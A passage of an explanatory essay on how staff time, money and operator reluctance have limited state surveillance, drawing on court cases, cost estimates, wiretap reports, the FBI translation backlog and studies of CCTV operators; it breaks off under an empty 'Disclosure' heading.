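# Practical constraints on surveillance and how automated analysis alters them

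## What separates the surveillance the law permits from the surveillance that happens?

Surveillance is the deliberate monitoring, by states or companies, of where people go, whom they deal with and what they say. Law sets some of the limits. A judge may have to approve a wiretap, or a statute may forbid an agency to keep certain records. But much of the surveillance that the law would allow has never happened, because people would have to watch from parked cars or listen to calls, and an agency would have to pay them and keep them working. A practical constraint is a limit that comes from staff time, money or willingness rather than from law.

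People have relied on practical constraints that they never voted for. The police followed only a handful of suspects at a time because following more cost too much, not because a legislature set that limit. So when a machine takes over part of the work, the amount of surveillance can change a great deal without any change in the law. The size of the change depends on which part the machine takes over.

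### Collection, analysis and follow-up

Surveillance has three stages. Collection means obtaining and storing data about people, whether or not anyone looks at it. Analysis means reading, listening to, linking or summarising the data. Follow-up is whatever someone then does about a finding, such as making a check or a visit, arresting someone or closing an account.

The investigation behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went through collection, analysis and follow-up. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police learned little about him except that he had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, so they obtained a warrant for Google's location records. Google had already collected these through its Location History service, which more than 500 million people worldwide had switched on and which logged a phone's position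 about every two minutes. Google first gave the police nameless records of 19 users whose phones were recorded within 150 metres of the credit union. Officers analysed the records by comparing the users' movements with what they knew of the robbery. They cut the list to nine and then to three, and only then received names. They followed up with further police work, and a grand jury charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie.

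The slowest stage limits how much surveillance gets done. If an agency can collect data on *c* cases a week, analyse *a* of them and follow up *f*, it completes no more than the smallest of those numbers. In an invented example, a unit records 1,000 hours of phone calls a week. Its five listeners hear 30 hours each, 150 in all, and find one lead in every 30 hours, which makes five leads a week. The unit's detectives could handle ten. Listening is the bottleneck, so tapping more phones would only add recordings that nobody hears. If the unit then gets software that goes through every call and finds leads at the same rate, it will have about 33 leads a week, but the detectives can still handle only ten. Analysis has grown nearly sevenfold, but output has only doubled because follow-up is now the bottleneck.

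The model leaves out two effects. An agency that can review recordings faster next year can go back to the ones nobody has time to hear now. People who suspect that someone is recording them may also be more careful about what they say, whether or not anyone ever listens.

### Staff time, money and reluctance

Staff time is the easiest constraint to count. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) assumes that following one person unnoticed takes five agents in a "surveillance box". They spread out around the target so that, whichever way the target turns, one of them has a clear path to follow and the others can take over later. Keeping five agents in place day and night for a year takes 5 × 8,760 = 43,800 hours of work. An officer with ordinary leave, training and sick days might work 1,700 hours a year, so one target requires about 26 staff. A unit of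 52 could follow only two people at a time, even if a judge approved two hundred such operations.

The result depends on the assumptions, though less than one might expect. Bankston and Soltani use 2,600 hours a year per agent, which is a fifty-hour week with no holidays. At that rate each target takes 17 staff, and the unit of 52 can follow three people. They also mention a report of FBI teams of six to eight agents. With eight posts and 1,700 hours per agent, each target takes 42 staff, and the unit can follow only one person. No plausible assumptions would let it follow ten. These figures cover only collection, and staff must also write up the movements, interpret them and act on them.

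Covertly tailing everyone in a country would take an impractical number of officers. Bankston and Soltani quote Judge Richard Posner, who in 2007 compared mass tracking by satellite with hiring "another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle". At 26 officers per target, even that many could covertly follow fewer than 400,000 people.

Money is a separate constraint from staff time, although the two overlap because wages make up most of the cost when people do the watching. An agency may have the budget for thirty more officers but need a year or more to train them, or it may have the officers but no money for overtime, vehicles or the fees that phone companies charge. Each operation also competes with every other use of the same funds, so a commander who wants a suspect followed for a month has to persuade someone that this suspect is worth the expense.

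The last constraint is operator reluctance. Operators (the officers, analysts, camera watchers and contractors who carry out surveillance) sometimes fail to watch or refuse to act because they get bored, use their discretion, fear blame if a case goes wrong, or object in conscience. This makes a unit of 52 effectively smaller than its headcount. Operator reluctance does not appear in any budget and is much harder to measure than hours or dollars.

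### The Jeep in *United States v. Jones*

The best-known judicial statement of the idea comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012). Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C. In 2004 the FBI and the city police began to suspect him of drug trafficking, and together they watched the club, trained a camera on its front door and tapped his phone. In 2005 they obtained a warrant to fit a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep, which he drove. The warrant gave them ten days and covered only the District of Columbia, but agents fitted the device on the eleventh day, in a public car park in Maryland. It tracked the Jeep to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days and produced more than 2,000 pages of data. The data connected Jones to a house that held $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to life in prison.

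An appeals court threw the conviction out, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. All nine justices agreed that the government had carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, for a majority of five, relied on the physical attachment of a device to private property to gather information. Justice Alito, for the other four, thought the attachment was trivial and the real intrusion was the month of tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Tracking a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Earlier radio beepers had not made this much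 easier. In one case from the 1980s, officers following a beeper lost the signal and needed a helicopter to find it again about an hour later.

Alito's remark comes from a separate opinion and is not the Court's holding, but he and Scalia hardly differed on whether the police could follow a suspect by eye. Scalia wrote that the Court's precedents suggest it would have been constitutional to follow Jones this way for four weeks, even with all the agents and vehicles that Alito listed. Alito pointed to the oddity that a few minutes with a tracker counted as a search under the majority's rule, while weeks of pursuit in unmarked cars did not. On either account, the police had been free to follow more or less anyone on the public roads for a month. They rarely did it because, as Alito put it, only an investigation of unusual importance could have justified the expense.

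Cost therefore reserved long surveillance for serious cases, as one might expect a legal rule to do, but only crudely. It protected many people whom the police had good reason to follow but could not afford to, and it did little to protect someone whom a determined official wanted to watch whatever the expense.

Justice Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Jones* and also wrote separately, came close to naming reluctance as well. She argued that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes the ordinary checks on abusive policing, which she listed, quoting an earlier case, as "limited police resources and community hostility". Community hostility is the resentment of the people being watched, but it presumably makes officers more reluctant to watch them when they have to work in the same streets. She also pointed out that the government can store GPS records and search them years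 later.

### Why American law permits so much

The third-party doctrine accounts for much of the surveillance that United States law permits. *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society* (Slobogin, 2012) describes it as the idea that officials need no constitutional justification to view or obtain anything that third parties outside the home can view or obtain. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged telephone booth, government conduct has counted as a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Court held that people who hand information to a bank or a phone company cannot reasonably expect it to stay private, because they take the risk that the company will pass it on. Obtaining that information from the company is therefore not a search, and the Fourth Amendment requires neither a warrant nor even suspicion. The Court applied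 this reasoning to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979.

Slobogin traces the same idea through decisions that involve no company. People who drive on public roads knowingly expose their movements, so the police may track them. Officers may look into a fenced yard from an aircraft, because any passenger on a passing plane could have done so. A related consideration is whether the police used technology that the general public also has, which might leave binoculars unregulated.

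The doctrine covered far less of daily life when the Court established it. In *Jones*, Sotomayor called it "ill suited to the digital age", in which people give companies the addresses of the websites they visit and the names of the medicines they buy in the course of everyday tasks. The Court has since narrowed it. A 2018 ruling excluded records from mobile-phone masts, and *Chatrie* does the same for phone location records, distinguishing both from phone numbers and bank records. Courts still apply the doctrine to other records. Fallon, a lawyer who writes on privacy cases, cites a Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

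A warrant requirement does not make surveillance as rare as it once was either. According to *Chatrie*, Google received its first warrant for the phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If constitutional law on location records changed in those years, it became stricter. But the work had become easy, since one request to one company could replace weeks of looking for witnesses. In July 2025 Google moved the records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants, so an engineering decision restored a practical constraint that an earlier one had removed.

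Slobogin observes that the United States, unusually among Western countries, lacks clear statutes on police investigation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 protects personal data held by companies, so customers do not give up legal protection by dealing with a bank, although separate rules govern the police. The gap between the surveillance the law permits and the surveillance that happens may well be narrower there. It still exists because in Europe, as in the United States, a judge's approval of an operation does not provide the officers to carry it out.

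### Following people and listening to them

Cheap collection removed the practical constraint from some kinds of watching decades before others. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explains the difference with a private detective in his 2023 essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. Hire the detective to put someone under surveillance, and the report will list where the person went, whom they met and what they bought. Hire the same detective to spy on that person, with a bug in the house or a tap on the phone, and the report will contain what they said. (In ordinary use "surveillance" covers both.)

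Both jobs once took a person's full attention. Then phones began to log locations and card companies to log purchases, and computers began to conduct surveillance, in Schneier's narrow sense, on everyone at once. A database can sort these records by time, place and account number. An analyst can list every red sedan that used a certain road last month.

Governments have long been able to intercept speech with wiretaps, and modern spyware lets them into people's phones. But *AI and Spying*, a later version of Schneier's essay for a law journal, points out that someone still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Software could help a little. States such as China censored posts that contained particular words or phrases, a method Schneier calls coarse and easy to bypass. A filter for "protest" misses people who agree to meet "for a walk" and catches a historian writing about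 past protests. Of the three stages, the first, collection, had become easy for speech, while analysis was still limited by how fast people could listen.

Automated analysis means analysis by any kind of software, including those word filters and much more capable tools. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as suspicious and not suspicious. A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, and many also handle images and sound. Language models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens.

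Schneier argues that language models will do for spying what the internet did for surveillance, because they can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page or sort millions of conversations by topic. He grants that the models miss some things and get others wrong, but adds that people do too. Both versions of the essay are forecasts without measurements of cost or accuracy, and they deal mostly with analysis. In one of his examples, a model finds everyone who is "planning to attend a political protest". This produces a list of names, but what happens to the people on it still depends on follow-up.

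## What did watching people cost when people did the watching?

Following one person covertly by car cost about $275 an hour in the early 2010s, and nearly all of that was pay. Bankston and Soltani made this estimate by pricing a five-agent surveillance box, on foot and in cars, along with six other ways of learning where someone goes. They wanted the figures for a legal test of when cheaper tracking goes too far. Even without that test, the figures show which expense disappeared as the technology changed.

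### The price of following one person

Bankston and Soltani based their cost estimates on an hour of an FBI agent's time, which they put at about $50. They started with an average base salary of $65,552 and added about a fifth for location, then a quarter for the long hours the FBI expects, then a third for benefits. That makes roughly $131,000 a year for 2,600 working hours.

Each method has a running cost, and some have a one-off cost as well. If *n* agents are on duty, the vehicles cost *v* dollars an hour to run, the one-off work and fees come to *F* dollars and the tracking lasts *T* hours, then

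cost per hour = 50*n* + *v* + *F*/*T*

A covert team in cars has five agents (*n* = 5) in five vehicles. Each car costs about $5 an hour to run at the tax authority's mileage rate, if the target drives a quarter of the time at 35 miles an hour, so the vehicles cost $25 an hour in total (*v* = 25). There is no one-off cost, so the team costs $275 an hour however long the job lasts.

The cost of a GPS tracker, by contrast, is fixed. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, which comes to $200 in pay, and a tracking company charges $40 a month for the data. Nobody has to be on duty while the tracker runs, so *F* is 240 and the other terms are zero. The hourly cost is $10 if the police track the car for one day and 36 cents if they track it for 28 days, as they did in *Jones*.

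The table gives the estimated hourly cost of watching one target. A radio beeper sends a signal that a nearby car can follow. A cell-site simulator, also called an IMSI catcher or Stingray, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones reveal themselves to it. The last three rows show what phone companies charged the police for a customer's location.

| Method | Agents on duty | Per hour, 1 day | Per hour, 7 days | Per hour, 28 days | Total, 28 days |
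|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $33,600 |
| One car | 2 | $105.00 | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
| Covert team on foot | 5 | $250.00 | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| Covert team in cars | 5 | $275.00 | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper | 2 | $113.33 | $106.19 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| Cell-site simulator | 2 | $105.00 | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
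| GPS tracker | 0 | $10.00 | $1.43 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, AT&T | 0 | $5.21 | $1.64 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location, T-Mobile | 0 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location, Sprint | 0 | $1.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $30 |

The number of agents on duty explains most of the rest of the table. Beepers and cell-site simulators still required two agents to follow the signal by car, so they cost about as much as an ordinary car pursuit. They saved money only because two agents could follow someone covertly, which had taken five. GPS and phone records removed the need for agents altogether.

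GPS tracking saves proportionally more the longer the police follow someone. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary on his website, Soltani calls it 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow a suspect, but that ratio is for a single day. Over 28 days, a covert team in cars costs 770 times as much as the tracker, because the team must be paid for every hour while the tracker's cost hardly rises. The technology therefore cut costs most for long surveillance, the kind Justice Alito thought had been rare because it was expensive.

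The estimates are rough, and some assumptions understate the human team's cost. If agents worked 1,700 hours a year instead of 2,600, each agent would cost $77 an hour and a covert car team $410. But fitting the tracker would cost more too, so the ratio of the team's cost to the tracker's over 28 days would rise only from 770 to about 790.

The costs that Bankston and Soltani left out matter more. They excluded the price of equipment, reasoning that an agency spreads it over many cases. This favours the cell-site simulator, because an agency that seldom uses one has few cases to spread the price over. They also excluded the cost of analysing the data. If an analyst paid $50 an hour spent two hours a day going through the tracker's output for 28 days, the analysis would cost $2,800, nearly twelve times the cost of collecting the data. The covert team would then cost about 60 times as much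 as the tracker, instead of 770 times. (The team would also have to write up its notes, so the true figure is somewhere in between.) A sixtyfold difference is still an enormous saving, but analysis would account for nearly all of the tracker's cost.

The prices are also old. The phone companies' charges date from August 2009, according to data the American Civil Liberties Union gathered, and the tracker's monthly fee dates from 2013. Sprint has since merged into T-Mobile. The table is too dated for budgeting an operation in 2026, but only a very large change in prices would alter the order of the rows.

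### The price of listening to one person

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 court-authorised wiretaps that ended in 2025, 873 from federal courts and 862 from state courts. That is about one for every 200,000 people in the country. The count excludes intelligence wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as the U.S. Courts' announcement *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes, so it covers little besides ordinary criminal investigations.

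The average wiretap cost $92,963, including installation and monitoring. Installed wiretaps ran for an average of 47 days, so they cost about $2,000 a day, or $82 an hour, compared with $275 an hour for a covert car team. But for most of those hours nobody is on the phone. If the target talks for one hour a day, the police pay around $2,000 for each hour of talk.

These averages are rough, because only 804 of the 1,735 orders came with cost data and a few very expensive cases can distort them. One 90-day federal wiretap in Michigan cost $2.8 million. The average for 2023 was about $1.7 million, which the U.S. Courts attributed to a single investigation in Suffolk, New York, with a reported total of $4.5 billion. That is more than a third of the FBI's annual budget, and it seems much more likely to be a reporting error than a real cost. In 2024 the average was back to $80,730. Drug War Facts'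 *Average Cost of Wiretaps in the US, 2013* quotes an official average of $41,119 for 2013, the year closest to Bankston and Soltani's estimates. The average cost of a wiretap has therefore more than doubled in twelve years, while consumer prices rose by roughly 40 percent. No new technology has cut the cost of wiretapping the way the GPS tracker cut the cost of following people.

The federal summary does not give the share of wiretap costs that goes to staff, although the courts do collect it. In the U.S. Courts tables for 2007, for instance, federal prosecutors gave each wiretap's total cost and its cost "other than manpower". The California Department of Justice publishes the split. Its *Electronic Interceptions Report* for 2025 covers 317 orders that cost $13.2 million, of which $12.1 million, or 92 percent, went to personnel. The real share is probably higher, because the counties leave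 out the regular wages of the officers involved. Santa Barbara County, for example, reported a cost of zero for three wiretaps that each had two monitors and a transcriber.

According to the county returns, San Francisco used 20 monitors on a group of seven wiretaps and spent $261,531, all of it on personnel. San Luis Obispo used 34 monitors and a legal clerk on a single wiretap. Some entries are clearly standard charges rather than careful accounts. In Riverside County, order after order lists four monitors, two agents and a technician at $18,000, with $2,000 for everything else. The exact split between personnel and other costs is therefore unreliable, but nothing in the returns suggests that equipment is a major expense.

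Most of what the monitors hear is of no use to them. One Los Angeles wiretap picked up 39,864 communications involving 2,479 people, and the police classed 3 percent as incriminating. It led to the seizure of about 324 pounds of methamphetamine, but somebody had to deal with the roughly 38,700 other communications. The proportion varies widely. On another Los Angeles wiretap, the police classed 85 percent of nearly 10,000 communications as incriminating. No one can know the proportion before listening. American wiretap orders add to the work by requiring the police to minimize the interception of irrelevant conversations, which has usually meant that a person on the line decides when to stop listening.

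Cost is only one reason wiretaps are rare. Judges may authorise them only where ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail, and each order lasts 30 days unless a judge extends it. Encryption has also become a serious obstacle. Police encountered it on 296 federal wiretaps in 2025 and could not break it on 269. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, but this fall should not be attributed to expense. However, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports one clear case of a staffing limit. The investigations arm of the Department of Homeland Security went from 133 wiretaps in 2024 to 23 in 2025, for reasons that included staff losses, reorganisation, government shutdowns and new priorities, according to the agency.

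### What it takes to watch a population

A police department that cannot afford to follow someone can usually decide against it. Some states have still tried to watch a large part of the population, and their staffing shows how far money and effort can extend surveillance done by people.

East Germany used more people to watch its population, relative to its size, than almost any other state. Historians who have studied the files of its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, estimate that it had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in October 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is about one officer for every 180 people and one informant for every 90. At the same ratios, the United States today would need about 1.9 million officers and 3.8 million informants.

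Yet even the Stasi could not have followed many people the way the FBI follows a suspect. At 26 staff for each target, its entire workforce could have kept about 3,500 people under covert watch day and night, or one East German in 4,700. So the Stasi depended on informants. An informant is already in the factory or the parish and needs no surveillance box, and the officer who runs one may spend only a few hours a month doing so. But the Stasi learned only what the informant happened to notice and chose to pass on.

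Democracies have the same staffing problem, with much smaller services. After the terrorist attacks of 2017 in London and Manchester, the British government asked the lawyer David Anderson to assess the internal reviews by the police and the Security Service, MI5. MI5 then had about 3,000 people under active investigation and had closed its cases on about 20,000 more. Following the 3,000 around the clock would have taken some 78,000 staff, at 26 per person, and MI5 employed about 4,000. It had to choose whom to watch, and it sometimes chose wrongly. Khuram Butt, who led the attack at London Bridge, was under active investigation when he struck, and Salman Abedi, who bombed the Manchester Arena, was one of the closed cases. It is far from certain that more staff would have stopped either man, but the practical constraint on surveillance did protect both of them, along with everybody else.

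China has some of the world's largest camera networks, but it evidently still finds uses for people who know their neighbours. Its informant network is far larger than the Stasi's ever was. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates from scattered local records that between 0.73 and 1.1 percent of the population serve as informants, or 10 to 15 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. The top of that range is the same share as in East Germany. In addition, cities divide their districts into "grids", typically of a few hundred households, and assign a worker to each one to keep records and report trouble. These workers also handle rubbish, repairs and welfare, so one cannot simply count them all as surveillance staff.

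Pei's figures are estimates from incomplete records, and the Stasi's own count of informants included people who had reported nothing for years, so both are safer to treat as orders of magnitude. They suggest that a state willing to spend heavily can recruit about one person in a hundred to report on the others, and that this lets it watch the population broadly but very few people closely.

### Recordings that nobody heard

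Recording a phone call takes the same effort whether or not anyone listens to it, so an agency can keep collecting long after its listeners have fallen behind. The best-documented case is the FBI's foreign-language material, which the Justice Department's inspector general examined in 2004, 2005 and 2009.

Reviewing intercepted foreign-language calls is hard to speed up. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005) explains that linguists go through thousands of hours of calls to find the parts that matter. People who suspect a wiretap talk in hints and code words, which the linguist has to recognise as well as translate. So the FBI could not hire just anyone who spoke Arabic or Farsi.

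More funding did not enable the FBI to translate all the audio it collected. The Washington Times (2004) reported that, according to the inspector general, the FBI had failed to translate nearly 500,000 hours of audio from terrorism and espionage cases since the attacks of September 2001. Over roughly the same period, funding for translation more than tripled, from $21.5 million to nearly $70 million, while the number of linguists grew by 37 percent, from 883 to 1,214. This was despite a considerable recruiting effort. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that the FBI approved an average of more than 200 linguists a year after it centralised recruitment in October 2000, up from fewer than 80 a year before.

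Even the most urgent recordings were often reviewed late. FBI director Robert Mueller had ordered that al Qaeda intercepts be reviewed within 12 hours. According to CBS News' *Terror Surveillance Backlog At FBI*, more than a third of those authorised by the secret intelligence court missed the deadline.

By 2009 the backlog was larger. The new audit covered recordings from 2003 to 2008 in terrorism and espionage cases, and from 2005 to 2008 in criminal cases. According to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*, nobody had reviewed 25 percent of the audio. Privacy SOS, a website that campaigns on surveillance, puts the unheard audio at 1.2 million hours out of 4.8 million. The FBI also had fewer linguists than in 2005 and had missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages.

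Listening to 1.2 million hours at normal speed, without stopping to translate, would have taken one person about 700 working years. All 1,214 linguists of 2004 would have needed seven months, if no new recordings came in and they did nothing else.

The reporter Allan Lengel wrote at the time that the FBI disputed the total, saying the inspector general had miscalculated and the real figure was about a tenth as large. That would leave some 120,000 hours, or 70 working years. The two sides never agreed on a number in public, partly because of the FBI's own bookkeeping. In 2005 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had found that the quarterly returns from field offices did not specifically report the backlog, or separate terrorism material from espionage material. Without those counts, the FBI would have had difficulty showing that the inspector general was wrong.

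The FBI also put its listeners where it thought the danger was greatest and left most of the other recordings unheard. Of the 1.2 million unheard hours, 1.1 million came from espionage cases and only 47,000 from terrorism cases. The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) had already quoted the inspector general's finding that none of the terrorism audio then waiting came from the highest-priority cases. By 2009 the FBI said it had cut the terrorism backlog by 40 percent. Such triage is sensible, but it works only if someone can tell which recordings matter before hearing them.

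Text was easier to review than recorded speech. A linguist can skim a dull page in seconds but needs most of an hour to rule out an hour of dull conversation. Between 2006 and 2008 the FBI collected 4.8 million pages of foreign-language text and reviewed all of them. But reviewers could keep up only while the amount of text was limited. In the same years the FBI collected 46 million electronic files and left 14.2 million, or 31 percent, unreviewed.

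### Monitoring that policy required

The FBI could choose what not to listen to, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons' own policy required it to monitor all of one group's messages, and it still fell behind.

Prisons ought to be the easiest place for surveillance. Inmates cannot leave, they communicate through channels the prison controls, and the legal objections to monitoring them are weak. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2006), prisons were supposed to put terrorists and other high-risk inmates on monitoring lists, read every letter those inmates sent or received, and read other inmates' mail at random. Many of the staff who read mail also monitored phone calls, so they had to divide their time between the two tasks.

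Fourteen years later, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General returned to the subject in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020). As of March 2018, federal prisons held more than 500 inmates with known links to terrorism. The prisons had failed to monitor thousands of these inmates' communications adequately, according to The Washington Times (2020). Inmates had gained access to email since the earlier report, which gave staff much more to read. Staff told the auditors that monitoring all the high-risk inmates and a random selection of the others was "just not possible" given the volume of email and the number of employees, according to the audit as quoted in The New American's *Federal Prisons Do Poor Job of Monitoring Terrorist Inmates' Communications, Audit Finds*.

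Some of the failures were serious. Staff did not flag a letter in which a high-risk inmate's wife said she intended to compromise an employee of his prison, and they missed an inmate's threatening letter to a television host. Cheaper analysis would clearly have helped here, and few people would object to it on privacy grounds. But faster reading does little good when prisons don't know whose communications to monitor. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found 28 terrorist inmates whom the prisons had not identified as such, and whose communications they therefore did not monitor properly.

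Video produces even more material than phone calls. In a hypothetical but ordinary town, 200 cameras record 4,800 hours of footage a day. If three people are on duty at all times and each concentrates on one picture, they see 72 hours of it, or 1.5 percent. They can cover more by glancing across a wall of screens, but less carefully, and lapses in attention reduce the figure further. The rest of the footage is useful mainly after a crime, when the police know which camera and which hour to look at.

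### The stage that stayed expensive

All these limits come from the hours that people must spend, but technology had reduced those hours for some tasks more than others. It had largely eliminated the hours needed to follow people before language models existed. Bankston and Soltani cite a 2012 survey in which 83 percent of more than 70 police agencies used GPS to track suspects. By then, phone companies had standard price lists for customers' locations, and some handled requests through self-service websites.

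Requests for customer records have since become routine. Verizon's *US Transparency Report 1H 2025* lists 84,813 subpoenas in six months, covering 154,943 phone numbers and other identifiers. Courts nationwide reported 1,735 wiretaps in all of 2025. Part of the difference is legal, since investigators can often issue a subpoena without going to a judge, and Verizon does not hand over the contents of messages or the location of phones in response to one. But a subpoena also takes the police very little work. Three-quarters of these covered a single identifier, and Verizon's answer is a record that a computer can search.

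In 2013, tracking a car by GPS for 28 days cost about $240, while the average wiretap cost $41,119, or 170 times as much. This comparison is not quite fair, because the wiretap figure includes the cost of people listening, but the GPS figure leaves out the time someone spends looking at the map. With the two hours of analysis a day from the earlier example, the tracker costs $3,040, and the wiretap is still more than 13 times as expensive. Police could see at a glance from a map of a month's movements that a car spent every Tuesday night at the same address, but they learned nothing from a month of phone calls until somebody had listened to them.

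## When do the people who carry out surveillance hold back?

Operator reluctance takes five forms: boredom, discretion, fear of blame, refusal on grounds of conscience, and disclosure of the surveillance to the public by an insider. Researchers have observed boredom and discretion by sitting in camera control rooms. Refusal and disclosure are rare, so the evidence on them comes from individual cases.

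### Boredom

In 2002 researchers spent fifteen eight-hour shifts in the control room of a shopping centre in south London. Guards staffed the room day and night and had fourteen cameras. *CCTV Beyond Penal Modernism* (2006) reports that somebody singled out a person or group for attention 84 times in those 120 hours. Only 29 of these cases, about one every four hours, began with an operator noticing something on a screen. The rest began with a call from a patrolling guard, a shop or the police.

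How often surveillance began depended largely on who was at the desk. The main operator was there for thirteen of the fifteen shifts but started only four of the 29 instances of surveillance. A colleague who mostly covered his breaks started 22. The main operator spent much of his time reading the racing pages, and at one point he seemed to be asleep. When the police asked for help finding two missing boys, he passed the message to the guards but did not look for the boys on camera. A manager reported them found fifteen minutes later.

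Besides being bored, the guards had poor relations with their employer. During the research the company dismissed one guard and demoted two, and several others were in dispute over their pay. Even the keen operator once saw a man leave with stolen books and sent nobody after him, because he thought too few guards were on duty. By the end of the research he too was reading the newspaper at work. The same researchers found railway staff and police in another London control room using their cameras actively, so better management can presumably reduce this kind of reluctance.

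One badly run shopping centre is weak evidence about camera systems in general, but most systems did not have an operator watching them all day. On a London high street, the researchers learned how 49 premises monitored their cameras. Of these, 38 monitored them irregularly and only five did so around the clock.

Some lapses have nothing to do with motivation. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a study of 13 control rooms and 38 operators, attributes them to badly configured equipment and poor pictures. Watching can also be unpleasant. *Life through a Lens* describes the private habits British camera operators use to cope with the effects of what they see.

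### Discretion about minor matters

The most detailed figures on what follows a sighting come from *Surveillance, Order and Social Control* (Norris, 1997), which describes 592 hours of observation in three British control rooms in 1995 and 1996. The rooms covered a large city, a county town and a poor inner-city borough. An observer shadowed 25 operators, one at a time, and recorded 888 cases in which an operator watched someone for more than a minute or responded to an outside request. Police went to the scene in 45 cases (5 percent) and made arrests in 12 (just over 1 percent). That is one police response for every 13 hours of observation and one incident with an arrest for every 49 hours.

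Most of the people the operators watched had done nothing, and more than a third were watched for no reason obvious to the observer, so it would be wrong to conclude that operators let 95 percent of offenders go. The operators also had no power to step in or to order the police to come, and they found it hard to persuade an officer to respond to a vague suspicion.

The cases in which police had grounds to act are a better measure of discretion. In 21 cases the tape probably held enough evidence to justify an arrest, but police made arrests in only 12. If those 12 were all among the 21, officers let people go in nine, or 43 percent. Norris found that police still settled incidents informally, as they had before the cameras, and sometimes ignored the recording.

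Police response depended more on the working relationship between operators and police than on what the cameras showed. The big city's control room was inside a police station, and it accounted for 32 of the 45 police responses and nine of the 12 incidents with arrests. The inner-city borough had three responses and no arrests. Its operators hesitated to call the police even when they had clear evidence of an offence, and when they did call, the police often didn't come.

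More recent research in Newark, New Jersey, also suggests that the outcome depends partly on who is watching. *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* (Piza and Moton, 2023) examined how long operators watched someone and whether they reported what they saw. It found that an operator's rank and gender affected these decisions, as did whether the camera covered a commercial area. Holding back can also make cameras less effective against crime. A trial in Newark added a camera operator and two patrol cars dedicated to following up sightings, and Piza et al. concluded that this cut crime more than cameras alone usually do. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from overcoming reluctance and how much from having more staff.

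### Fear of hostility and blame

Sometimes a whole institution holds back because it expects the public to object. *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, by Norris and Armstrong, describes a large city where the cameras could easily have caught motorists breaking traffic law or evading vehicle tax. The police liaison officer said the cameras were not to be used for this because it would spoil the "feel-good" factor they were supposed to create among shoppers. Another scheme's written code let police take over the cameras to keep traffic moving, but not to enforce minor traffic rules.

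Public hostility stopped a much larger project in Birmingham. In 2010 the police put up more than 200 cameras around two largely Muslim districts. Many read number plates, and some were hidden. Officials had presented the scheme as ordinary crime prevention, but the money, about £3 million, came from a counter-terrorism fund. Residents found out and protested. The police covered the visible cameras with bags, never switched the system on, and took it down in 2011.

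Fear of blame can also lead operators to carry out more surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that an analyst may reasonably worry more about being blamed for ignoring a warning that turns out to be real than for acting on a false one. The article offers no measurements, but the incentive is easy to see. For example, it seems unlikely that the British government would have responded to the 2017 attacks with an inquiry into MI5's investigations of thousands of harmless people.

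### Refusal

The American telephone company Qwest refused a surveillance request that some of its competitors are thought to have accepted. USA Today reported in 2006 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the U.S. government, had asked the big phone companies for their customers' call records after the attacks of September 2001. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal authority. According to his lawyer, he learned that it had none and concluded that handing over the records would break telecommunications law. His reasons were at least partly legal, but outsiders can hardly tell how much he acted from conscience and how much from fear of lawsuits.

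It is uncertain how much the refusal harmed Qwest. Nacchio later claimed, while defending himself against insider trading charges, that the NSA had punished the company by withholding valuable contracts. He was convicted and sentenced to about six years in prison. The jury did not hear his claim about the NSA, and no court has found that the prosecution was retaliation.

The price of refusing a legal order is clearer. In 2007 Yahoo declined to give the government its users' communications without individual warrants and challenged the demand in the secret intelligence court. It lost. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, and Yahoo complied in 2008 while it appealed. It lost the appeal as well, and the public did not learn the company's name for years. (AI suppliers now face similar choices, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its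 models for mass domestic surveillance.)

### Disclosure

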